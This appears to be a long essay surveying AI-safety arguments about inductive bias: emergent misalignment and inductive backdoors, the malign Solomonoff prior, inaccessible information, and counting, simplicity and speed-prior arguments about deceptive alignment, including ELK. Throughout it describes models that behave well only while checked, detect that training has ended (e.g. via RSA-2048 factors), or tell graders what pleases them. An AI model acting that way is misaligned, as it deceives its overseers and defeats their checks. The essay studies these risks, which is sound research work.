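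"Use old names for birds" fits these examples, but to a network with no earlier training, the names would be 208 arbitrary strings. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on plenty of 19th-century text, where such names are more common, and a general shift towards that kind of text makes all of them more probable at once. The compression account would predict this shift if pretraining had made "write as if it were the 19th century" a rule with a short description.

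The "inductive backdoors" of the title are behaviours triggered by a cue that the model never saw in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. The fine-tuning data did not link 1984 to those goals, so the model must have learned the link in pretraining.

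### What the experiments cannot tell apart

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* groups the explanations of emergent misalignment into three kinds. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. Others attribute the misalignment to the intent or context that the data imply, and others to properties of the training process. The studies behind these explanations used different set-ups, so researchers can't yet use the results to choose between them.

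Li and colleagues present the most direct evidence against a general evil persona. They measured how far the original model's internal representation of each test prompt was from the average for the training prompts. Prompts that were farther away produced less misalignment after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the strongest result, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was close to zero.

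That average is misleading, because the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. A persona could also fade with distance if training tied it to certain kinds of prompt. The same paper has stronger evidence against a *single* persona, from directions in the network's internal activations that distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

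Simplicity is also hard to separate from how *available* a feature is, meaning how strongly it stands out in the network's representation. Clarke and colleagues use a linear regression with a weight penalty to show how availability can settle an ambiguous case. Suppose two features always occur together, with sizes 3 and 1, and the output should be 1. The smallest weights that produce it are 0.3 and 0.1, so the larger feature supplies 90% of the output. Neither feature is simpler in any ordinary sense, but the larger one contributes more because it needs a smaller weight to produce the same output.

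In a pretrained language model, biases towards simple rules, available features, pretrained concepts and stable solutions would largely favour the same outcomes. If pretraining has given the model a strong representation of malicious characters, that representation is highly available. A rule that uses it takes few extra bits to describe, and the weight change that turns it on is probably small and stable. Any of these biases would then favour that rule, so observing that the model learned it can't show which bias was responsible.

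To separate them, researchers need to change one factor while keeping the others fixed, and a few have begun to vary the earlier training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study by Tice and colleagues (2026) that compared four sets of pretraining data. Narrow fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment under all four, including the one that had produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one feature of the pretraining data, but all four models had presumably still learned about human malice. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of fine-tuning that altered a model's default persona made later fine-tuning generalise more broadly. This is better evidence that a model's existing concepts affect how broadly it generalises.

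The relationship with model size also has several possible explanations. Larger models may have richer concepts, or they may learn more from the same number of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, and nearly all of the relationship comes from models above 200 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between prompts from the model's activations before fine-tuning, so the prior clearly matters. But it isn't the only influence, because they also found that the pattern of misalignment in a given model depended on which narrow dataset it was fine-tuned on.

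### When the same biases help

Developers routinely rely on broad generalisation. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that models fine-tuned mostly on English instructions could also follow instructions in other languages. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a similar result for honesty: training a model to be truthful in one domain made its answers more accurate in others. A narrow rule, such as "be truthful about these topics", would also have fitted that training data. If fine-tuning always produced the narrowest rule that fits, developers would have to teach honesty one subject at a time.

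A preference for simple rules can also lead networks to use the intended rule. In the digit experiments, the networks relied mainly on shape over a range of training-set sizes, although the watermark predicted the label better. At those sizes, the improvement in prediction was too small to outweigh the added complexity of memorising the watermark patterns. With enough extra data from the same distribution, the networks switched to the watermark.

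## Why an accurate predictor could still fail catastrophically

Suppose a learner uses Solomonoff induction, and the true program is 110 bits long. A rival is only 100 bits long and agrees with the true program on every input so far, but it will give a different answer to one future input. The rival starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the true program's weight, and agreeing on the data leaves that ratio unchanged. If we ignore all other programs, the true program's weight when the future input arrives is

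$$\frac{2^{-110}}{2^{-110}+2^{-100}}=\frac{1}{1025}.$$

The learner gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.1% and loses $\log_2 1025$, or about 10 bits. This is well within the bound on total error, which allows it to lose up to 110 bits more than the true program. Averaged over a million predictions, the loss is about 0.00001 bits per prediction. The learner then sees the correct answer, drops the rival and makes no more mistakes. But if the question was whether a dam could hold another metre of water, and the operators relied on the wrong answer, the correction comes too late.

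Sterkenburg considers calling a predictor universally reliable if it converges on every computable sequence, but such a predictor can still make a serious mistake at any particular step.

The example assumes that the wrong program is shorter than the true one, and this needs explaining. The obvious way to write a program that fails at the millionth input is to copy the true program and add an exception. Specifying "the millionth input" takes about 20 bits, so that program would be about 130 bits long and start with about a millionth of the true program's weight. Paul Christiano has an argument for how a program could be shorter than the true one and still go wrong at a critical moment.

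### Explaining the data indirectly

Christiano's first premise is that drawing programs at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like. If a universal prior is based on an awkward language, the best explanation of some data may be a program that first sets up a better language and then uses it to describe the data.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes an imaginary language, python^10, in which programmers must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. But the `exec` instruction runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and a program that uses it needs only 66. If a program has 1,000 letters and digits, the direct version has more than 10,000 characters, while `exec` adds just 44 to the ordinary Python version. So nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 would be ordinary Python inside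 an `exec` instruction. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of these programs would bypass it.

Christiano argues that a reasoning agent could improve on a random program by much more than an interpreter, which has no goals. Even an agent that knew nothing about its particular world could rule out most hypotheses, because they would not explain why it exists or would make its choices irrelevant. It could also think about which kinds of description are reasonable, whereas a universal prior's language is fixed in advance.

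His next premise is that such an agent may be cheap to specify. A program could then explain the data by specifying an agent and letting it make the predictions. Suppose this program has length $\ell_A$ and loses $L_A$ bits on the data, while a direct description of the world has length $\ell_D$ and loses $L_D$ bits. The indirect explanation has the higher posterior weight if

$$\ell_A+L_A<\ell_D+L_D.$$

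Suppose the direct description takes 10,000 bits and predicts perfectly, and the agent takes 2,000 bits to specify. The agent has the shorter total description if its prediction errors add fewer than 8,000 bits while it learns what the world is like.

The formula helps resolve a disagreement in the comments on Wyeth's essay *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). One commenter says that a general learner running some program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. Another replies that describing a world can easily take more bits than describing a learner. The first commenter is right about a learner whose code has to contain the world's description. But a learner can also infer the description from the data, which makes its code shorter but causes errors early on. Such a learner does better overall than the direct description only if its own prior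 fits the world better than the original prior does, by more bits than it takes to specify the learner. Christiano's first two premises are reasons to expect this.

Xu's last premise is that the agent may predict well only while someone is checking. Agents with many different goals would have a reason to predict accurately, because an inaccurate predictor soon loses influence. Once nobody can check an answer, or one answer matters more than all later ones, the same agents may have a reason to predict falsely. The agent works out when this happens from its goal and circumstances, so the program doesn't need any extra length to specify it. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a predictor which turns malign must be more complex than one which doesn't.

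The step from a better prior to a goal-directed one seems to be the weakest in the argument. A more suitable language improves a prior without giving it goals, and a list of common regularities might too. Christiano argues that the simplest good priors will be goal-directed in the sense of trying to predict well, but this is a judgement about programs nobody has written down. An agent that cared only about accuracy would also have no reason to give false answers deliberately, although Xu suggests that it might try to make the world more predictable.

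### Inaccessible information

Christiano worries about treacherous predictors of this kind, but also about predictors with no hostile aims. These might answer some kinds of question much better than others, which could put people at a disadvantage against AI systems whose goals depend only on the easier questions.

Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also give correct answers about it. All other information is *inaccessible*. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say by waiting for her to speak. The model may also represent what she is thinking, because this helps it predict her words, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts in the same way. Forecasts of the distant future are a borderline case, because Christiano is unsure whether a model trained on forecasts for the next day would also be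 accurate about the next year.

Suppose developers reward the model for plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts. An honest policy would translate the model's internal representation of those thoughts into words. The *instrumental policy*, as Christiano calls it, would give whichever answer it predicts the graders will like best. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* points out that a description can seem plausible to people but be far from the truth.

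If the model can predict its graders well, the instrumental policy scores at least as high as the honest one, because it can give the true answer whenever that answer scores best. The instrumental policy may also be simpler, because it mostly reuses the model's existing ability to predict people, while the honest policy needs extra machinery to put the model's internal representations into words. The hospital's prescription network has the same problem, since imitating the pharmacists fits its labels better than judging safety does.

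This becomes a safety problem if people must compete with AI systems that don't share their limitation. People who can get reliable answers only to checkable questions would neglect other important things. Christiano compares them to a company that makes every decision by running quick experiments on things it can easily measure. Such a company would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and lose the ability to hire. An AI system trying to make as many paperclips as possible might not have this limitation. If the number of paperclips is accessible, the system can use all its knowledge, including facts about politics and people's intentions, to choose plans that increase that number.

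People specifically need access to information about which plans leave them in a good position, but the danger arises if any ambitious goal is accessible and someone builds a system to pursue it.

One reply is that human judgement extends to new questions. If a model can predict what someone would say after thinking for a very long time, people may be able to use that prediction in place of the facts they can't check. Christiano doubts that such methods would reach all the information that matters. His definition is also hard to apply in practice, because a model that gives correct answers about unchecked facts looks the same from outside as one that gives plausible false answers.

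This worry requires neither deception nor an agent inside the predictor, so it doesn't depend on the more elaborate argument about Solomonoff induction, which has attracted most of the objections.

### A simple universe that predicts ours

Christiano set out that argument in 2016. It relies on Solomonoff induction penalising programs for their length but not their running time. Xu considers several programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room, and another simulates the whole Earth. A third simulates the universe from its beginning and then finds the person. The third takes far longer to run but may be shorter than the second, because the universe probably had simpler initial conditions than the Earth did. Most of the third program would consist of instructions for finding the person.

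A fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has very simple laws and its inhabitants find the person themselves, this program could be the shortest. Christiano's story is roughly that life evolves in the simple universe and spreads through it. A civilisation there discovers that its physics can be written as a very short program, and infers that its own behaviour affects what universal priors predict. Some of its members, who care about what happens in other universes, look for cases where someone uses a universal prior to make an important decision, and work out what data that person will have seen. They then arrange their own world so that a simple rule for reading it produces those data, followed by whatever prediction serves their purposes.

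A program's *output channel* is its rule for reading output from the world it simulates. In one of Xu's examples, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control its output by moving iron. This program is too complicated to have much weight, so a civilisation seeking influence would look for channels with shorter descriptions.

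Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. The rules take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit into an 8-by-8 square, which takes 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals might take 2. Xu's total is about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By contrast, someone making an important decision with a universal prior might have a million bytes of observations.

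That comparison overstates the simulators' advantage. A million bytes of observations may have a much shorter description, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. If our own universe has simple laws, most of the observations might follow from those laws and the observer's location. The simulators' program has to be shorter than that description, which could be far shorter than a million bytes. Xu also has no evidence that a pattern as small as 8 by 8 leads to intelligent life.

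The simulators have one more advantage, which people in this debate call the *anthropic update*. They need to predict well only where an important decision depends on a version of the prior that favours them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all the other cases, the simulators can give each remaining one between a billion and a trillion times as much probability. This gives them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits, three to four times the 100-bit rival's advantage over the truth.

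### The cost of locating the prediction

Whether the simulators' program is really shorter depends on how many bits it takes to say where to read the prediction. Wei Dai gives a simple version of the comparison, which Wyeth quotes. Suppose both universes have the same laws of physics $P$ but different starting conditions, $I_R$ for the real one and $I_S$ for the simulators' one. Writing $K$ for the length of the shortest description, the two programs have lengths of about

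$$K(P)+K(I_R\mid P)+K(\text{place in the real universe})$$

and

$$K(P)+K(I_S\mid P)+K(\text{place of the simulation}).$$

The laws cancel, so the result depends on the starting conditions and the two places. The second sum doesn't include a separate description of the simulators' technology and plans because they evolve from the starting conditions.

Wyeth denies that a civilisation could multiply its weight by a trillion by running a trillion simulations. If a program has to specify which simulation to read, picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 extra bits. Each of the trillion programs then has about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have, so together they have only about as much weight as that one simulation.

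*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* raises a different objection. The inhabitants of a simulated universe may be able to infer its laws, but they never see the output channel. For example, a machine with ten internal states and three tapes of binary symbols has 80 possible situations. In each one, it may output 0, output 1 or output nothing, so there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, they could do no better than chance at guessing the right rule, however intelligent they were. Specifying the right rule takes about 127 bits.

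Christiano accepts the point about guessing but denies that it defeats his argument, because reading a particular camera on Earth also requires a special output rule. In his illustration, which uses made-up numbers, one rule in $2^{1000}$ reads a given camera and one in $2^{600}$ reads the most energetic events in the universe, so a civilisation that writes its message in those events has an advantage of 400 bits. He adds that a civilisation could write the same message in many places at once, and could ignore all the rules that produce nothing intelligible. In the Game of Life, for instance, the data on a computer's disk would be a scattered and moving arrangement of cells, but a civilisation could display the same data in one fixed cell over consecutive time steps, which is much simpler to describe.

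The same essay gives a reason to doubt that a civilisation would try. Someone choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 1 or 0 doesn't flip a coin and then act as if the gamble were sure to yield 1. Similarly, inhabitants who have no idea how their world's output is read would have little reason to use resources on a guess. Christiano replies that trying could take very few resources. A civilisation that commits to the project with only 1% probability reduces the weight of the resulting predictions by about 7 bits. If it wants influence, it can do at least as well as it would by guessing at random.

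The objection I find most telling in that essay would need no claim about motives.

A program could make the anthropic update directly, by stating a preference for data that important decision-makers are likely to see, without simulating a civilisation that arrives at that preference. If this program is shorter than the simulators' program, the prior gives it more weight, and it has no goals. Christiano agrees that the outcome depends on constants such as this difference in length. Nobody has calculated them for any universal machine, so both sides are relying on intuition.

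### Computational limits

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist objects that the simulators could not do the reasoning the argument requires, because the universal prior is uncomputable. A civilisation inside a computer program can't use it and can only simulate people who use some computable substitute.

A practical substitute for the universal prior would probably favour fast programs. It would give very little weight to a program that waits for life to evolve before predicting anything, because such a program is extremely slow. On this view, the simulators have no influence over practical substitutes, even though they understand them. They can influence the universal prior, but can't work out what influence they want.

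The simulators would also have trouble simulating someone whose predictor runs the simulators' own program. They would have to simulate themselves, along with everything else in both universes, and this copy would always run behind the original. By the time the copy reached the moment when the person reads a prediction, the simulators would have long passed that moment in their own history and could no longer change what they did.

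One respondent answers that people often influence a decision without fully simulating it. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can play well even if they treat later moves as random. Nostalgebraist replies that some approximations leave out something essential. For example, the thin layer of slowed air next to an aeroplane's wing takes up almost no space, but a model that omits it gets the forces on the wing wrong. A chain of civilisations approximating one another might go wrong in the same way, but neither writer shows whether it would.

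It is also unclear whether the simulators would want to influence the universal prior. If they use similar reasoning to find out where they are, they would be corrupting a method they depend on. Xu notes that if everyone distrusts the prior, nobody will use it for decisions, so nobody gains by influencing it. This protection fails if one civilisation with enough computing power uses a close approximation of the prior before it understands the danger.

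### Whether the influence is a mistake

Wyeth used to reject the argument for another reason. If the universal prior assigns a high probability to our being in a simulation and to the simulators intervening, perhaps a reasonable person should believe the same. The simulators' influence would then be part of an accurate view of the world.

Wyeth changed position after recognising that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Its hypotheses describe a stream of observations, which could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera. It therefore treats its location in a decision-maker as a surprising fact that takes bits to specify. The hypothesis that the observations come from a simulation needs fewer of these bits, because simulators would mostly simulate decision-makers. People know in advance that anything making predictions about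 the universe is part of the universe, so they don't find this location surprising and don't need simulators to explain it. Wyeth compares the mistake to arguing that God must exist because it would be unlikely to find oneself a thinking being instead of a rock.

This is a good reason to regard the influence as an error, but it doesn't show that the influence is large. Wyeth lists many conditions it depends on. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because it may take many bits to specify a very late time. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with other civilisations with different goals. Our universe must also be computable, or the simulators would need far more simulations to include it.

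The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an expected intervention fails to happen. Wyeth argues that moments with short enough descriptions to be obvious targets become rare over time, so the learner should eventually conclude that it isn't in that kind of simulation. This could take many years, and the expectation of an intervention might affect important decisions in the meantime. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question matters for AI safety at all.

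Some commenters think a better decision theory would solve the problem, because simulators would have no reason to simulate an agent that refuses to do what they want. Others reply that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like an ordinary belief about what will happen, not an attack, and that the agent needs such beliefs before it can use any decision theory to choose an action.

### From Solomonoff induction to neural networks

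Christiano thinks that neural networks may have a similar problem, because they can also represent a very broad range of functions. But a network that computes each answer in a limited number of steps can't simulate a universe until life evolves in it. The argument applies to networks only if training builds a smaller kind of agent out of the network's own computations, and that agent learns about the world from the training data.

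Limiting computation doesn't exclude goal-directed programs. Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length and running time still has a bound on total error, but a commenter on Wyeth's essay points out that a goal-directed program can also predict very well on average. It can stay within the bound and save its false predictions for when they are most useful to it.

A review published with Xu's essay argues that a powerful network could be vulnerable to simulators even without running their universe. If it favours simple explanations of its own observations, it might reason in general terms about who would be likely to simulate it and what they would want. The reviewer thinks it is dangerous to rely on the network being too weak to do this, because later networks will be stronger. A reply to the review expresses doubt that anyone should be very confident in such a long chain of reasoning.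 A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay expects a system built from a language model to discount such scenarios much as people do. The commenter thinks the argument applies mainly to theoretical designs with a separate component that accepts whatever the prior implies about where the system is.

Efficiency matters more for networks than for Solomonoff induction. An agent has to spend some computation working out that accurate prediction serves its goal, while a direct predictor can spend that computation on the prediction itself. One of nostalgebraist's respondents accepts that a learner which already made the best possible use of its computation would be safe, because no agent inside it could predict any better. Real training methods are not that efficient, so such an agent could still arise. Penalising running time might help, because the agent needs the extra computation.

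Local search also changes the argument. A Solomonoff mixture contains every program from the start, so a short agent has its full weight before any data arrive. Gradient descent has only one set of parameters at a time and changes it in small steps. It may never reach a compact agent if a half-built one doesn't improve the predictions. It could also reach an agent to which a Bayesian learner would assign a low probability, because the optimiser has different biases. A 10-bit difference in description length therefore doesn't mean odds of 1,024 to 1 in a trained network. A trained network also doesn't necessarily retain the true hypothesis, as the Bayesian learner did with a weight of 1/1025.

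The experiments on emergent misalignment are relevant to one of the premises, because they suggest that something like a character with goals may take little extra information to specify once pretraining has supplied the concepts. But those models gave harmful answers openly, to ordinary questions, rather than behaving well until nobody could check them.

More direct evidence would come from networks trained only to predict. Researchers could look for a general planning process inside such a network and test whether its predictions depend on it. They could also build a small network that uses a planner to predict, then continue training it. If training replaced the planner with a direct computation, that would be evidence against the idea that agents are the more efficient solution, at least at that scale. Researchers could also compare the planner with the direct computation using the efficiency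 measure that Soligo and colleagues applied to narrow and general solutions.

Researchers could also test the network by asking it questions whose answers they know, while giving it reason to believe that nobody can check some of the answers. An honest but limited predictor might make more mistakes on unfamiliar questions, but those mistakes should not consistently favour one outcome. Mistakes that favoured one outcome only on the supposedly uncheckable questions would suggest that the network was pursuing an aim. Finding no such pattern would be weaker evidence of honesty, because a network that recognised the test would have the same reason to answer correctly as it had during training.

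## Penalising size and running time

Solomonoff induction penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, and Christiano's story about simulated civilisations depends on this. An obvious remedy is to penalise running time as well. This might also work against a deceptive model inside an ordinary network, because working out how to deceive takes computation that an honest model doesn't need.

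### Length, time and circuit size

A *description-length penalty* gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, as in Solomonoff induction. A *running-time penalty* reduces a program's weight according to the number of steps $t$ it takes. Used alone, a running-time penalty generalises badly because it favours programs like a table of the right answers to every training question, which is very fast but has no answers to new questions.

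The *speed prior* combines the two penalties. It gives each program a weight proportional to $2^{-C}$, where

$$C=\ell+\lambda t.$$

Each unit of running time adds as much to the penalty as $\lambda$ bits of program length. A weaker time penalty replaces $\lambda t$ with $\log_2 t$, so a program that runs a trillion times longer than another is penalised by only about 40 extra bits. Some writers use "speed prior" for the time penalty alone, which is why *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* has both words in its title.

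A related measure, *circuit size*, counts the logic gates in a circuit without loops. A program that repeats ten instructions a million times is short, but the equivalent circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition, so circuit size measures the total amount of computation. *Circuit depth*, the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, measures how long the computation takes if gates can work in parallel.

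### An honest model against a deceptive one

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three models that all choose actions by planning. The first is honest and stores a good approximation of what its trainers want, which it pursues. The second stores some very simple goal. In every training episode, it works out that it must do well to reach the outside world, infers what its trainers want, and does that. The third stores both goals and a test of whether training is over. For example, it might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has publicly factored, because trainers could not fake those factors.

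All three models need a planner and knowledge of the world, so only the differences between them matter. In this example, which uses invented figures, the honest model needs 500 bits to state its goal. The model that infers its trainers' wishes needs 50 bits for its own goal and 3 million extra steps per episode. The model that stores both goals needs 580 bits and 100,000 extra steps per episode.

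| Bits per million steps | Honest | Deceptive, infers | Deceptive, stores both | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50 | 580 | Deceptive, infers |
| 100 | 500 | 350 | 590 | Deceptive, infers |
| 150 | 500 | 500 | 595 | Tie |
| 200 | 500 | 650 | 600 | Honest |

With no penalty on time, the model that infers has $2^{450}$ times the weight of the honest model. At a penalty of 200 bits per million steps, the honest model has $2^{150}$ times the weight of the one that infers. The ranking reverses at $450/3=150$ bits per million steps, where the penalty on the 3 million extra steps equals the 450 bits saved. The model that stores both goals has less weight than the honest model at every penalty rate, because it contains everything the honest model does and more.

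Nobody knows how size trades off against running time in real networks. The essay suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out again, because a search has to consider wrong candidates. It compares this with chess programs, which need an exponential increase in computing power to match a few years of better heuristics. The essay presents this as an intuition and calls for others to test it.

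The essay also points out that the argument fails if the network has a memory that lasts between episodes, as an AI agent does when it keeps notes from one task to the next. The model could then work out its trainers' wishes once and write them down. If it spread the 3 million steps over 1,000 episodes, the ranking would reverse only at 150,000 bits per million steps.

The comparison also assumes that training ends at whichever model the prior favours most. But a network might acquire a bad goal early, realise it is being trained, and then protect that goal. The honest model may also generalise badly, because its goal is only the simplest one that does well on the training data.

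### The counting and simplicity arguments

The expectation that deceptive models need fewer bits comes from two older arguments. Joe Carlsmith sets out the first in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote at length. It has roughly four steps:

1. To score well in training, a model that isn't deceptive needs a fairly specific goal.
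2. A deceptive model can score well with almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. More deceptive models than honest ones therefore score well.
4. Other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a model of the more numerous kind.

Carlsmith finds a vaguer version of the argument more convincing. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up deceptive and still score well, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something about training prevents it. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

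The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger is a leading proponent of the simplicity argument:

1. Among models that score equally well, training favours the one whose algorithm has the shortest description.
2. An honest model's description has to include the goal that the trainers intended.
3. A deceptive model's description can include any goal, however simple, because the model can infer the intended goal from knowledge it needs anyway.
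4. The simplest model that scores well is therefore probably deceptive.

Step 3 applies only to a model that already understands its situation and can plan far ahead. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarises Hubinger's case, explains that for such a model the outcome depends on the inductive biases of gradient descent.

The two arguments become one if we count programs. If every program has 500 bits in which to state a goal, only one setting of those bits states the intended 500-bit goal, but $2^{450}$ settings begin with the simple 50-bit goal, because the other 450 bits do nothing and can take any value.

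### Counting functions or counting programs

Belrose and Pope object that the same kind of argument would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so by this argument training should produce one of them.

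One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 19,999 possible answers and, as in the modulo-19 example, nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong elsewhere. The fraction that get even half of the other additions right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen. The counting argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

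Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why trained networks generalise well. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data, and found weights that fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. These weights were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

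Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on each face, but if every orientation were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on their corners.

Hubinger accepts that counting functions is a mistake and replies that one should count programs, or settings of the weights. If a rule for addition needs 200 bits of a 20,000-bit program, the other 19,800 can take any values, so at least $2^{19{,}800}$ programs of that length add correctly. A table of 992 sums needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone, which leaves at most about 5,800 for the rest of the program. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that contain such a table by a factor of roughly $2^{14{,}000}$.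 The counting argument then predicts that learners generalise.

This makes counting defensible as a method, and it fits the experiments on small networks, where far more weight settings produced a simple function than a complex one. But it makes the conclusion about deception harder to reach, because someone now has to show that more weight settings produce deceptive models than honest ones. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to do that count. Counting programs of varying length may be a poor substitute, because training adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed.

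Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks keep a goal in a separate "slot" whose contents could be swapped for something simpler. They add reasons to expect honesty. For example, networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability that deception arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

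That figure expresses much more confidence than their argument supports. They give good reasons to reject one way of counting, but rejecting an argument for deception isn't strong evidence of honesty. The success of ordinary generalisation is also weak evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model would do well on held-out examples too.

A discussion below their essay makes a similar point about CoinRun. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to teach the agent to seek it, although many odder rules would also have fitted those levels. This suggests that the simplest remaining rule was the intended one. But the CoinRun agent had no representation of being in training. A deceptive model that had one would also pass the extra levels, so adding them would not select against it.

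According to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), people who make counting arguments expect the more numerous outcome "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer one. The disagreement is largely about whether the known biases of neural networks are such a reason. Those biases have been measured mostly on tasks where deception was impossible.

### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

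If simplicity favours deception, a strong enough penalty on computation might still exclude it. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* conjectures that, for any set of tasks that doesn't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive. The reasoning is that a deceptive model has to keep track of its trainers' goal as well as its own while doing the task, and a sharp time penalty would rule out this extra computation.

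Christiano had raised the question as an open problem, and Hubinger offered a counterexample based on minimal circuits, the ones with the fewest gates. It goes as follows:

1. Take a large set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Storing a separate solution to each task takes more gates as tasks are added, while one general learning procedure can handle them all. If each stored solution needs 10,000 gates and the learning procedure needs a million, learning is cheaper once there are more than 100 tasks.
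2. The smallest circuit that does well on the whole set therefore contains a learning procedure. For each task, it searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs that model.
3. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive model. This could happen if the cheapest search looks for *simple* models, and the simplicity argument is right.
4. Combine the tasks into a single task that begins by choosing one of them at random.

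If there are $N$ tasks, a circuit $\pi$ has an average performance on the combined task of

$$V_*(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i(\pi),$$

which is the same as its average over the separate tasks. Exactly the same circuits therefore reach the required level, and the smallest of them is still the one that contains the learning procedure. So there is a single task whose smallest adequate circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs.

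The outer circuit in this example searches for a good model and has no hidden aim, but the penalty that made the circuit small doesn't require its search to prefer small models. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes one failed attempt to solve it.

The algebra in step 4 is sound, but it uses no property of deception and would prove the same thing about any trait a learned model might have. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions in steps 2 and 3. Search uses gates on candidates it rejects, so some direct method that nobody has thought of might be smaller. The penalty also limits the inner model to some extent, because the circuit needs enough gates to run it. But a circuit with enough gates for the hardest task has spare capacity on easier ones, which a deceptive model could use without increasing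 the penalty.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also expresses doubts about the proof. A penalty on computation probably can't guarantee honesty in a system that learns as it runs, but it may still make deception less likely.

### Penalties that favour honest reporting

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, puts the penalties to a different test. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

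People can label the answers only in cases simple enough for them to understand. Two reporters fit those labels equally well. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree if a thief tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. This is Christiano's contrast between an honest policy and an instrumental one, made specific enough to compare their size and running time. The report assumes the labels are free of mistakes, because any mistake, like the misprint in the pharmacists' handbook, would favour the human simulator.

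#### Complexity

A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a complete model of how people reason about the world.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, but the translator's dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulator takes 1 million bits and the translator takes 1% as many bits as the predictor. The translator is then a tenth of the simulator's size if the predictor takes 10 million bits, but ten times its size if the predictor takes a billion. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question makes the translator smaller, since it then needs only a few dictionary entries, but those entries can still grow without any obvious limit.

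#### Computation

The simulator has to reason through its model of a person to answer even one question, whereas the translator may be able to look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out. A penalty on computation could therefore favour the translator.

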